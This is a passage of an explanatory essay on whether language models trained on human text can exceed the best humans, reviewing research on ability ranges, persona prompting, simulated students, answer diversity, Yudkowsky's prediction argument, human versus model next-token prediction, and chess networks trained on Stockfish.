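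| Number of fields | Chance if abilities are unrelated | Chance if the correlation is 0.5 | People alive, at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 770 | 10 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 13,000 | 600,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 106,000 | 75,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 730,000 | 11,000 |

The correlation makes a huge difference because a few people have an extremely high *G*. Someone in the top one per cent in all 20 fields typically has a *G* about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a *G* that high, a person needs only average luck in the specific parts to clear the bar in almost nine fields out of ten. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and if it were weaker, far fewer people would be in the top one per cent in all 20 fields.

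On these figures, about 11,000 people would have the aptitude to be in the top one per cent in 20 fields. Nobody is an expert in that many, because expertise takes years to acquire. If each field took seven years, 20 of them would take 140. In most learned professions, training also matters more than talent for reaching the top one per cent of humanity, because so few people enter each profession. Even a mediocre radiologist is in the top one per cent at reading X-rays. A person has to train for 20 such professions one after another, whereas developers train a language model on the writing of every profession in a single run of weeks or months.

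Breadth is the strongest argument for calling a system superhuman when it matches experts in every field but surpasses none of them. It is also useful, because many problems cross fields. A dispute over a drug patent may need a chemist, a lawyer and a translator, and each has to explain things to the other two. One system with all three skills could notice a connection that none of the specialists could see.

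The natural human comparison for such a system, though, is a panel of specialists, which has the same breadth. The system's advantages over the panel are speed, cost and not needing to coordinate between members. Its answer to a question within a single field would be no better than the relevant specialist's. The system also has to be able to apply its knowledge at an expert's level, because breadth of knowledge isn't enough by itself. A good library holds expert writing on every subject and isn't considered superhuman.

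A stronger objection is that no real system is an expert in every field. Human polymaths are rare because the probabilities of expertise in each field multiply, and the same is true for machines. If a system had a 95 per cent chance of reaching expert level in each field, independently of the others, it would have a 36 per cent chance of reaching it in all 20 of 20 fields and a 0.6 per cent chance in all 100 of 100. GPT-4 was uneven even within a single exam. By Martínez's estimates, it beat 69 per cent of successful candidates on the multiple-choice questions but only 15 per cent on the essays. Weak spots also do more harm in a broad system, because people will consult it about fields they don't know, where they are least likely to notice a mistake.

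Most of the argument still holds if the system is an expert in many fields rather than every field. No person is an expert in 40 fields, so a system that reached expert level in 40 out of 100 would have a wider range than anyone alive, even if it failed in the other 60. But its users could not assume that it was an expert in whatever they asked about. Breadth can justify calling a system "superhuman" if the person making the claim specifies which fields it covers and how good the system is in each.

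### How wide is the human range?

A system's position within the top one per cent matters more the longer systems stay there. If the range of human ability is narrow compared with the range AI moves through as it improves, a system that matches a good expert will soon surpass the best one, but if the human range is wide, this could take years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, defends the narrow view in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In his lectures he drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left-hand end and a long empty stretch to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have brains of nearly the same design, while the chimpanzee's is much further from both. He thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at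 a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky associated that end with things like the planet-sized computers of science fiction, though he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

*Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a page of readers' replies to the essay, contains a good objection to the argument from brain design. A mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same reasoning the distance from a mouse to Einstein would be tiny. Another reader doubts that intelligence is one quantity. If it isn't, no single line could show how far apart people are.

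The case for a wide range of human ability starts from what people achieve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the largest group. Everyone in these comparisons was good enough to be in the field, so the range across the whole population should be wider. AI Impacts concedes that such large differences may not be common, and that some may come from learning or from skills other than thinking.

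AI Impacts answers the argument from brain design with the example of runners, whose bodies also have nearly identical designs, though the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations could keep people's abilities different whether the human brain is easy or hard to improve on. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. AI Impacts therefore concludes that the spread of human ability, by itself, is very little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

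More direct evidence comes from how long machines have taken to get from one end of the human range to the other. AI Impacts has collected several cases, including those in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a test of sorting photographs into categories.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
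|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

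For chess, AI Impacts starts with a program rated about 800 and ends with Rybka 1.2, which reached 2902 when the best human rating was 2851. The early figure comes from a graph without a stated source, but if it is right, programs gained an average of 43 points a year. At that pace, they would have taken about ten years to get from the 99th percentile of today's FIDE list to the level of the best human.

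The table is weaker evidence than it looks that the human range is wide in general. Most of the tasks are board games, as AI Impacts points out, and the much shorter ImageNet figure covers only the distance from an untrained person to a trained one. Researchers also lack data for many other tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate attempt to time these crossings, found that developers test some programs only against experts, so there is no record of when those programs passed beginners. The number of years also depends on how much money and computing power people put into a problem, so a field that attracts a hundred times the investment may cross the same range much faster.

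Language models have improved quickly on at least one human test. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates and its successor, GPT-4, was at the 62nd. On a bell curve, that is a gain of about 2.4 standard deviations in one generation of models, slightly more than the distance from an average person to the top one per cent. This is only one exam, and the essay marks are in doubt, but it suggests that models can cross a wide range of human achievement in little time. However, going from the 62nd percentile of bar candidates to the level of the best lawyer in the country would take a much larger gain than going to the 99th percentile, and a bar exam is too easy to measure the difference between those two levels.

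## Does a model of human text reproduce the whole range of ability or only the average?

In Martínez's trials, GPT-4 did much better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with a detailed prompt than with a plain one. Since one model can perform at several levels, the claim that language models capture the upper end of human ability could mean three things. It could mean that a model writes at every human level as often as people do, so that 1% of its texts are as good as the top 1% of human texts. It could also mean that a model can write at the top level when prompted to, or that it does so by default.

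Any of these can be true without the others. A base model that reproduces human text in its true proportions writes mediocre text by default, because most human text is mediocre. An assistant that always writes like an expert no longer reproduces those proportions. A model might also write somewhat better when asked but never reach the top, because its training text had too few examples of the best work.

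A model trained on strong and weak writers can write like either, rather than like somebody halfway between them. For example, if a base model's training text gives Australia's capital sometimes as Canberra and sometimes as Sydney, the model will write one or the other.

### Guessing the author

The usual explanation of how one model can write at many levels is that its training text comes from a mixture of authors. Experts and beginners continue a text differently, so a model that predicts well has to estimate from the words so far what kind of author is writing. It then weights each kind of author's likely next words by how probable that kind of author is.

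Suppose that experts write 1 per cent of the texts on a subject, and that a cue such as the correct use of a rare technical term appears in 50 per cent of their texts and 0.5 per cent of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 texts, the cue appears in 500 of the 1,000 by experts and 495 of the 99,000 by other people. A text with the cue therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being by an expert. A second cue of the same strength, independent of the first, would appear in 250 of those 500 expert texts and only two or three of the 495 others, which raises the chance to about 99 per cent. Each cue multiplies the odds that an expert wrote the text by 100, from 1:99 to 100:99 and then to 10,000:99.

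Two cues can therefore make a rare kind of author almost certain, but only if each adds information. A second technical term that nearly always accompanies the first adds almost nothing. Each cue must also be more common in experts' texts than in other texts, which may not be true of a boast of expertise. If "I am a world-renowned authority" is as common in advertisements and bad novels as in the work of real authorities, the chance of an expert author stays at 1 per cent. A well-posed technical question is a better cue. Cunningham quotes a blogger's remark that a more intelligent question gets a more intelligent answer from ChatGPT, just as a more Spanish question gets a more Spanish one.

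A base model can slide from expert to amateur writing within a page, because its own output also becomes evidence about the author's ability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the author is an expert, and the model's next sentence contains a mistake that 5 per cent of experts and 50 per cent of other people would make. The chance drops to 9 per cent, and the rest of the text will probably continue at the lower level.

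Some of the evidence from real language models is anecdotal. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous writer janus describes a prompt that didn't mention the web forum LessWrong, but for which the base model of GPT-4 gave substantial probability only to LessWrong commenters as the source. For a proper test, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million online chess games. The training text included no ratings and no rules. Karvonen also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The classifier was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same classifier on an untrained network, so the model had learned to estimate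 how good the players were.

Karvonen also showed that the estimate affects the model's play. He averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added the difference, a "skill vector", to the model's internal numbers while it played against Stockfish, weakened to a rating of roughly 1300.

| Start of the game | Win rate, unaltered model | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
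|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

One explanation Karvonen offers for the model's lost wins after random opening moves is that such moves look like the work of terrible players, so the model continued the game as terrible players would. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of those wins. In normal games it raised the win rate by less than 3 points, so the model had little hidden skill. Karvonen suggests this is because the model was weaker than the average player in its training games, who was rated 1690.

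That last result points to a limit of the mixture view, which explains how a prompt can call up expert writing only if the model has learned to produce it. Training rewards this learning less when experts are rare. Suppose that learning to predict a group of authors properly would cut the penalty on their texts by 0.1 per token. If the group writes half of all texts, the average penalty falls by 0.05, but if it writes 1 per cent, the average falls by 0.001. A model with limited capacity will learn the common authors first. It may recognise an expert's text and still continue it with only a passable imitation.

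### The model and its characters

An argument posted on an internet forum in April 2023 distinguishes a model's ability from the ability visible in its text. If a base model generated a billion conversations without a prompt, none would be between people with an IQ of 400, because the training text contains no such people, and the typical one would resemble a typical human conversation. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model itself has an IQ of 100, because a prompt that opens a discussion between two mathematicians produces something very different. A reader can judge how clever a character in the text is, but the model "is not its characters", so its output sets only a lower bound on its ability.

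A model's best work sets a lower bound on its ability, so judging it by its average sample can underestimate it. If the best proof a model has written is at the level of a good doctoral student, its ability is at least that high, but it may be no higher. The argument allows for greater undiscovered ability without giving any reason to believe in it. To show that a model surpasses the best people, somebody has to get it to produce work that does, or find the ability by examining its internals. Even the lower bound needs some care, because a single brilliant paragraph may be luck or a passage the model has memorised.

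In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, apply the same distinction to assistants. They compare a base model to an author who has learned to write a vast range of characters. On their account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They cite evidence that the network uses the same internal patterns for the Assistant as for human and fictional characters, and that some of these patterns exist before post-training. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains.

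If they are right, an assistant performs by default at the level of the character its developers chose, within the limits of what the model can write. A mistake could then come from the character or from the model's own limits. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they think the model itself probably lacks the answer. A mistake understates the model's ability only if the model could have given the right answer, and readers can't tell that from the text alone.

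Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a way to tell the two explanations apart in chess. They studied Maia-2, a program that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make, mistakes included. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They then trained classifiers to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the program's internal numbers. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed across rating settings, so the program's internal numbers still contained information about a threat when its chosen move ignored it.

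The researchers next retrained only the program's last layer, which turns its internal state into a move and holds about 8 per cent of its adjustable values. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The share still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest setting, so the improvement didn't depend on teaching the layer the right move for each weak state.

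This is strong evidence that a model with weak output can be capable of much better play, at least in the case of Maia-2. It doesn't show ability above the level Maia-2 already shows, because the researchers chose positions that it gets right at its highest setting. At settings between 1800 and 1999, retraining raised the share of best moves only from 89.4 to 91.2 per cent. The top setting also covers all players rated 2000 or more, so Maia-2 can't be set to play like a grandmaster. Jiao and colleagues add that they have not shown the same mechanism in language models, where skill and knowledge are much harder to measure.

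### Asking for an expert

If a model can play an expert, asking it to do so ought to improve its answers. Many users believe this, but the studies reviewed in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) have found mixed results. Xu and colleagues (2023) and Kong and colleagues (2024) reported better reasoning when they gave models an expert role. Zheng and colleagues (2024) then tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit, and Kim and colleagues (2025) found that role-play could make reasoning worse.

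Hu and colleagues tested six models with twelve personas, including experts in mathematics, coding and the humanities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the models got 71.6 per cent of the questions right with no persona. A minimal expert persona lowered the score to 68.0 per cent, and a long, detailed one to 66.3 per cent. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one.

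The personas did help with some written answers, which another language model marked out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to format, tone and attention to the user's request. In the science answers, for instance, the persona added no new facts but produced a structure that scored higher.

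Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, behaved differently. Hu and colleagues tested two that had been trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. Every persona improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the relevant field helped no more than a random expert. The researchers think the extra text prompted the models to reason for longer. If so, the gain did not come from imitating a more able author.

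These results are evidence against the claim that a user can get a model to write at the top level just by asking for an expert, but they don't show that the model lacks the ability. On the mixture view, a label is a weak cue, and Hu and colleagues suggest that it may also interfere with recall by drawing the model towards following instructions. Post-training may already have made the Assistant about as accurate as the model can be, in which case adding a persona wouldn't help. MMLU also can't measure much of the upper tail, because a competent specialist knows the answers to its questions, and the best specialists in the world differ from competent ones mostly in other ways.

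### Asking for a schoolchild

A model that reproduced the whole human range should also be able to do badly on request. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged about 8 to 11, who had given more than 71,000 answers to reading questions. The researchers asked each model to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 and told it that the pupil might not always be right. The models still got between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent of the answers right, while the pupils in the comparison group got 68.7 per cent.

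The simulated pupils' scores had the wrong spread as well as the wrong average. Balog and Bakken measured the difference between two sets of scores on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Two halves of the real pupils differed by 0.006. The simulated pupils differed from the real ones by 0.634 to 0.773, depending on the model, because nearly all the simulated pupils had almost perfect scores. Random guessing came closer, at 0.518, although it got only 37.8 per cent of the answers right. Stronger models matched the real pupils less closely than weaker models from the same developer did.

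The sampling settings explain little of this. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which favours more likely answers. If a perfect imitator gave the right answer a probability of 69 per cent and a single wrong answer 31, that temperature would raise its score to about 76 per cent, not 96. The wording may explain more. The most common answer among pupils is usually the right one, so a model that gives the typical answer to each question separately gets a score that no typical pupil gets. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by changing the procedure so that their system first takes a limited number of facts from the text and then answers from those facts alone, as a child with a small working memory might.

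Other attempts to simulate test-takers have had similar problems. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a "curse of hyperaccuracy" in earlier work on a science test. Researchers measured how consistently a model's answers improved as the prompt asked for higher ability. GPT-4 scored 0.74, lower than the weaker GPT-3.5 at 0.86.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports more success with mathematics questions. Its simulated classes ranked the questions by difficulty much as real American pupils did, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 depending on the grade. But the simulated pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47 per cent of questions, not much better than chance. Most of the weaker models again simulated pupils better than the stronger ones did. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in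 Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) warns against relying on such correlations, because they don't show whether a model's ability matches that of a particular grade or changes predictably with the persona.

These experiments refute the claim that assistants reproduce every level of human ability in its true proportion, at least when a prompt just asks them to. The lowest levels are the first they fail to reproduce. This gives some support to the claim that assistants write near their own best by default, but their best on a children's reading test is no evidence about the upper tail of adult ability.

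A missing upper tail would also be hard to detect with tests like these. Balog and Bakken compared the models with 1,198 of the pupils, so the top one per cent is about 12 children. A simulation that matched the pupils perfectly but left out those 12 would score about 0.005 on the scale of difference, less than the 0.006 between two halves of the real pupils. A useful test of the tail would need the same difficult questions to be answered by many top performers, who are scarce by definition.

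### Fewer different answers

Learning to predict text preserves the variety of human writing, but reinforcement learning rewards a high average score. If raters give one metaphor 8 out of 10 and another 7.9, the model maximises its score by writing the first one every time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which preserves some of the variety, but training still favours a few well-rated answers.

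*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models give similar answers. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, at a temperature of 1. A separate program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

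When Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and sorted 750 answers by the comparison they made. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles, as well as 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven answers. Most of the rare ones, however, came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1 per cent used a river.

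Schaeffer and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is to the similarity score itself. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team's figures include people, and if eight people in ten also compared time to a river, the models would have lost no variety.

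Blaming post-training would require comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they mention shared training data and training on text from other models as possible causes. Hu and colleagues give a clearer case of later training removing a behavior. Their reasoning models were made from models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, but after further training on examples that contained no refusals, they refused none. A skill that is rare in the base model could fade in the same way if later training never uses it, though this case doesn't show that any expert skill has faded.

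Rare answers are also not necessarily good. A strange metaphor may be bad, and a narrower range can be an improvement if most of what disappears is poor. The narrower range is a disadvantage when someone wants the best of many attempts. Suppose that the quality of a base model's texts follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that post-training raises the mean to 1 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.3. A single text from the assistant will usually be better than one from the base model. But the best of 1,000 texts will average 3.2 for the base model and 2.0 for the assistant, and the base model's best text is better on average from about nine attempts onward. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, so a user can recover some of the spread without the base model. Someone still has to recognise the best of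 the thousand texts, and few people can do that for work at the top of a field.

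## Does learning to predict people stop paying off at human level?

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so a base model could go on lowering its penalty after it had matched every person whose writing it learned from. He makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay about OpenAI's GPT models and others like them. It challenges the natural assumption that, because people wrote the training text, training would stop rewarding improvement once a model matched the ablest of them.

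### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list picked two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict that 89 comes next. Factoring is easy with small numbers. But an ordinary computer can multiply two primes hundreds of digits long in a fraction of a second, and no known method would let it factor the product within a lifetime.

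Training rewards a model for factoring the product, whether or not the author could. If the primes have four digits, there are 1,061 candidates, and a model that gives each the same probability gets a penalty of about 7 on the first prime. A model that could factor the product would get a penalty close to zero.

Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can start with some texts, hash them, and list each hash followed by its text. A model that reads the hash first would have to reverse the function to predict the text. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage this, or to factor the products of large primes. The examples only show that a predictor may need far more ability than the writer did.

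The same gap appears in ordinary documents. Researchers write the results section of a scientific paper by running an experiment and reporting what happened. A model that has read only the earlier sections has to predict the outcome, which the researchers may not have known when they designed the experiment. A journalist can report an election result that nobody could have forecast. Authors may have spent hours on a passage that the model must predict as it goes along.

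People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake somebody will make takes close knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, with all their errors, without being error-prone herself. He also imagines someone who is asked to invent words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that gave "mongo" a 20 per cent chance after hearing the first three words could play the speaker convincingly, but it would be much cleverer than the speaker. He says he isn't claiming GPTs have reached this level.

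The chess program Maia-2 is like the actress in one narrow respect: it predicted weak players' blunders even though its internal numbers held information about the threats those players had missed.

### Text as a record of the world

Yudkowsky quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who described text as a shadow of the processes that cause it, so that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. People typed most of the text on the internet, but they were often recording data from a thermometer, a stock exchange or a telescope.

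Training a model to predict logged games between chess engines rewards it for playing chess at a superhuman level. A person may have posted the moves, but an engine such as Stockfish chose them, and no human plays that well, so the model can predict them accurately only by working out what Stockfish would play. Such games can teach the model to play as well as the engine, but only because someone had already built a superhuman engine.

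Training text that reports enough experiments may contain a pattern that no scientist has noticed, and a model that found the pattern would get a lower penalty on every result that fits it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay, uses doctors' writing as its example. Suppose that a patient's notes describe vague symptoms in March and a tumour on a scan in June. The doctor who wrote the March entry didn't know about the tumour, but training still rewards a model for inferring it from the symptoms, even if no doctor could.

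The reward for better prediction does run out eventually, but the limit depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on human ability. No predictor of fair coin tosses can do better than giving heads and tails 50 per cent each. If the March symptoms fit ten diseases equally well, even a perfect model can only give each of them a 10 per cent chance.

### Does an open-ended task produce an open-ended model?

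Critics of the essay mostly accept that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but they doubt that this shows much about what a trained model will be able to do. One of them imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on it would probably guess, win a third of the time and learn nothing about encryption.

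Training also gives a model of limited capacity little reward for learning rare skills, just as it does for learning rare authors. If one token in a billion belonged to a list of four-digit primes, learning to factor them would lower the average penalty by at most seven billionths. The comparison with an actress has a similar problem. Nobody can predict a truly random slip, and the most efficient way to predict a consistent misconception may be to reproduce the reasoning behind it, which would make the model more like the person than like the actress.

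Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Critics object that this compares perfect performance on one task with ordinary human performance on another. Human tasks have no upper limit either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory of predictive coding, in which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. If that theory is right, people train on an open-ended prediction task too. A physicist could keep improving her predictions of a particle detector's readings until she had a complete theory of physics, but very few people make much progress toward one.

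Defenders of the essay reply that it concerns only what training rewards. They take "being an actual human" to mean a human level of ability, and point out that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, leaves room for improvement above that level. This answers the argument that models must stop at human level because humans wrote the data. But it also makes the essay's claim much more modest, since we can't infer how well a particular program plays chess from the fact that chess leaves room for superhuman play.

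A model might also predict text very well without being much use for solving problems. When a document announces a proof of a famous unsolved problem, its author is almost always mistaken, so a good predictor will continue it with a flawed proof. The model might be able to write a better proof, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so there.

One critic suggested testing whether a model forecasts the outcome of a news story better by predicting it directly or by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for people. Such copying would be useful, but it would give less reason to expect the model to reason better than the people it copied.

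A reader who reviewed the essay in 2024 thought the dispute was already losing practical importance, because developers were adding synthetic data and training on human ratings. But it still matters to the question of how much of a model's ability can come from prediction alone.

### People against models at guessing the next token

Language models passed people years ago at next-token prediction, the task models are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people predict passages from the web one token at a time. The participants saw the correct token after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, got 56 per cent right. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller, did better than every participant. Practice seemed to make little difference.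 Seven participants made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

Part of the gap may arise because people aren't used to dividing text into tokens, which can be fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62 per cent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because whole words are easier for people or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

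Training also rewards more than guessing the most likely token, since a model has to give a probability to every token. People can't do that for 50,000 tokens at a time, so in a second experiment 54 people saw two possible next tokens, one real and one written by a small model, and stated how confident they were in each. The researchers used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate people's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as someone choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. People's estimated perplexity was higher, and therefore worse, than that of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

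This second result is weaker evidence. The calculation assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities, and it heavily penalises people who are confident and wrong. Shlegeris and colleagues think people scored poorly partly because they find it hard to state probabilities.

People disagree about whether either result is superhuman. A superhuman Go program beats the best players from a large population, who have trained for years, but nobody has predicted tokens professionally. Shlegeris and colleagues say that some people might, with enough practice, beat GPT-2 small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about eleven times as large. They think even the best people are very unlikely to beat much larger models.

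A more basic objection is that few people care about the task. GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, but its own writing was much less coherent than theirs. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, down to whether the author will write "that's" or "that is". One critic compared the result to training a robot to copy tennis players and calling it superhuman because it could predict their next muscle movement, even if it couldn't win a match. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may still be bad at planning, and that models may have beaten people at prediction partly because they can store more general knowledge.

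Later research supports the explanation from stored knowledge. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare models' predictions with how fast people read. People read expected words faster, so a model whose predictions match theirs should also predict their reading times. In earlier studies, models that predicted the next word better also matched reading times better. From around 2022 the relationship reversed, because the newest models could predict many words that readers did not expect.

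Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to expect "Tupelo", but many readers never learned the name or have forgotten it. Models can also recall a word exactly from thousands of words earlier in the same text. The largest mismatches include proper names, which fits this explanation, although Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary. The comparison is also with average readers, and a biographer of Elvis would also expect "Tupelo".

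Models therefore kept benefiting from learning to predict text after they became better at it than people. But if Oh and Linzen are right, much of the gain came from remembering facts already written down, so it is poor evidence that models can infer things no author knew, such as the result of a new experiment.

### Learning from a chess engine

Chess is a more direct test of whether a stronger source produces a stronger model. Karvonen's small language model learned from the moves of human players and was weaker than the average of those players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) also started from human games, 10 million from the website Lichess, but trained their networks to predict estimates from the chess engine Stockfish 16 instead of the players' moves. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move in each position, estimating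 the chance of winning after it, which produced about 15 billion estimates.

The networks were transformers, the design that most language models use. To choose a move, a network predicted Stockfish's estimate for every legal move and played the move with the highest prediction. Unlike Stockfish, it did not search through possible continuations. The table gives ratings from a tournament among programs.

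| Program | Adjustable values | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Medium network | 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Large network | 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | – | 2711 | 99.8% |

Against people on Lichess, the large network reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Lichess ratings are relative to its own pool of players, so this doesn't put the network above Carlsen. The rating comes from 174 games, and the researchers gave the network a little help by letting Stockfish choose between the network's best moves when it was already winning easily. Even so, the network played far better than the typical Lichess user whose games supplied the training positions. Memorisation can't explain this, since almost every new game soon reaches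 positions that were not in the training data.

The large network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, so it should score only about nine points in 100 games against it. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", their name for that version of Stockfish. Networks that learn by playing against themselves don't need an oracle. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one such network, BT4, that also plays at grandmaster level without search.

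A stronger source did not help either, at least for a small network. The network solved 84.0 per cent of the puzzles when trained on estimates that Stockfish made in 0.05 seconds each, and 83.3 per cent when Stockfish had ten times as long and its estimates were presumably better. The times in between gave 85.4 and 84.3 per cent. Enlarging the network from 9 million to 270 million adjustable values, by contrast, raised its rating by 274 points. The network's design also matters. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation by improving how the network represents the board.

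These results support the critics' point about limited capacity. Training would have rewarded the networks for matching Stockfish exactly, but none did, and the small network gained nothing from a better teacher.

Chess games on the web are also a poorer source than these judgements, because they usually record only the moves played. Ruoss and colleagues found that small networks trained to predict only Stockfish's best move were about 250 rating points weaker than networks trained on the same number of its estimates of winning chances. A general language model also has to divide its capacity between chess and everything else people write about. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model trained on general text, did not play like an engine, despite any engine games in its training text. Its Lichess rating against mostly computer opponents was 1755, compared with 2299 for the large chess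 network.

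## How can a model that imitates people outdo the best of them?

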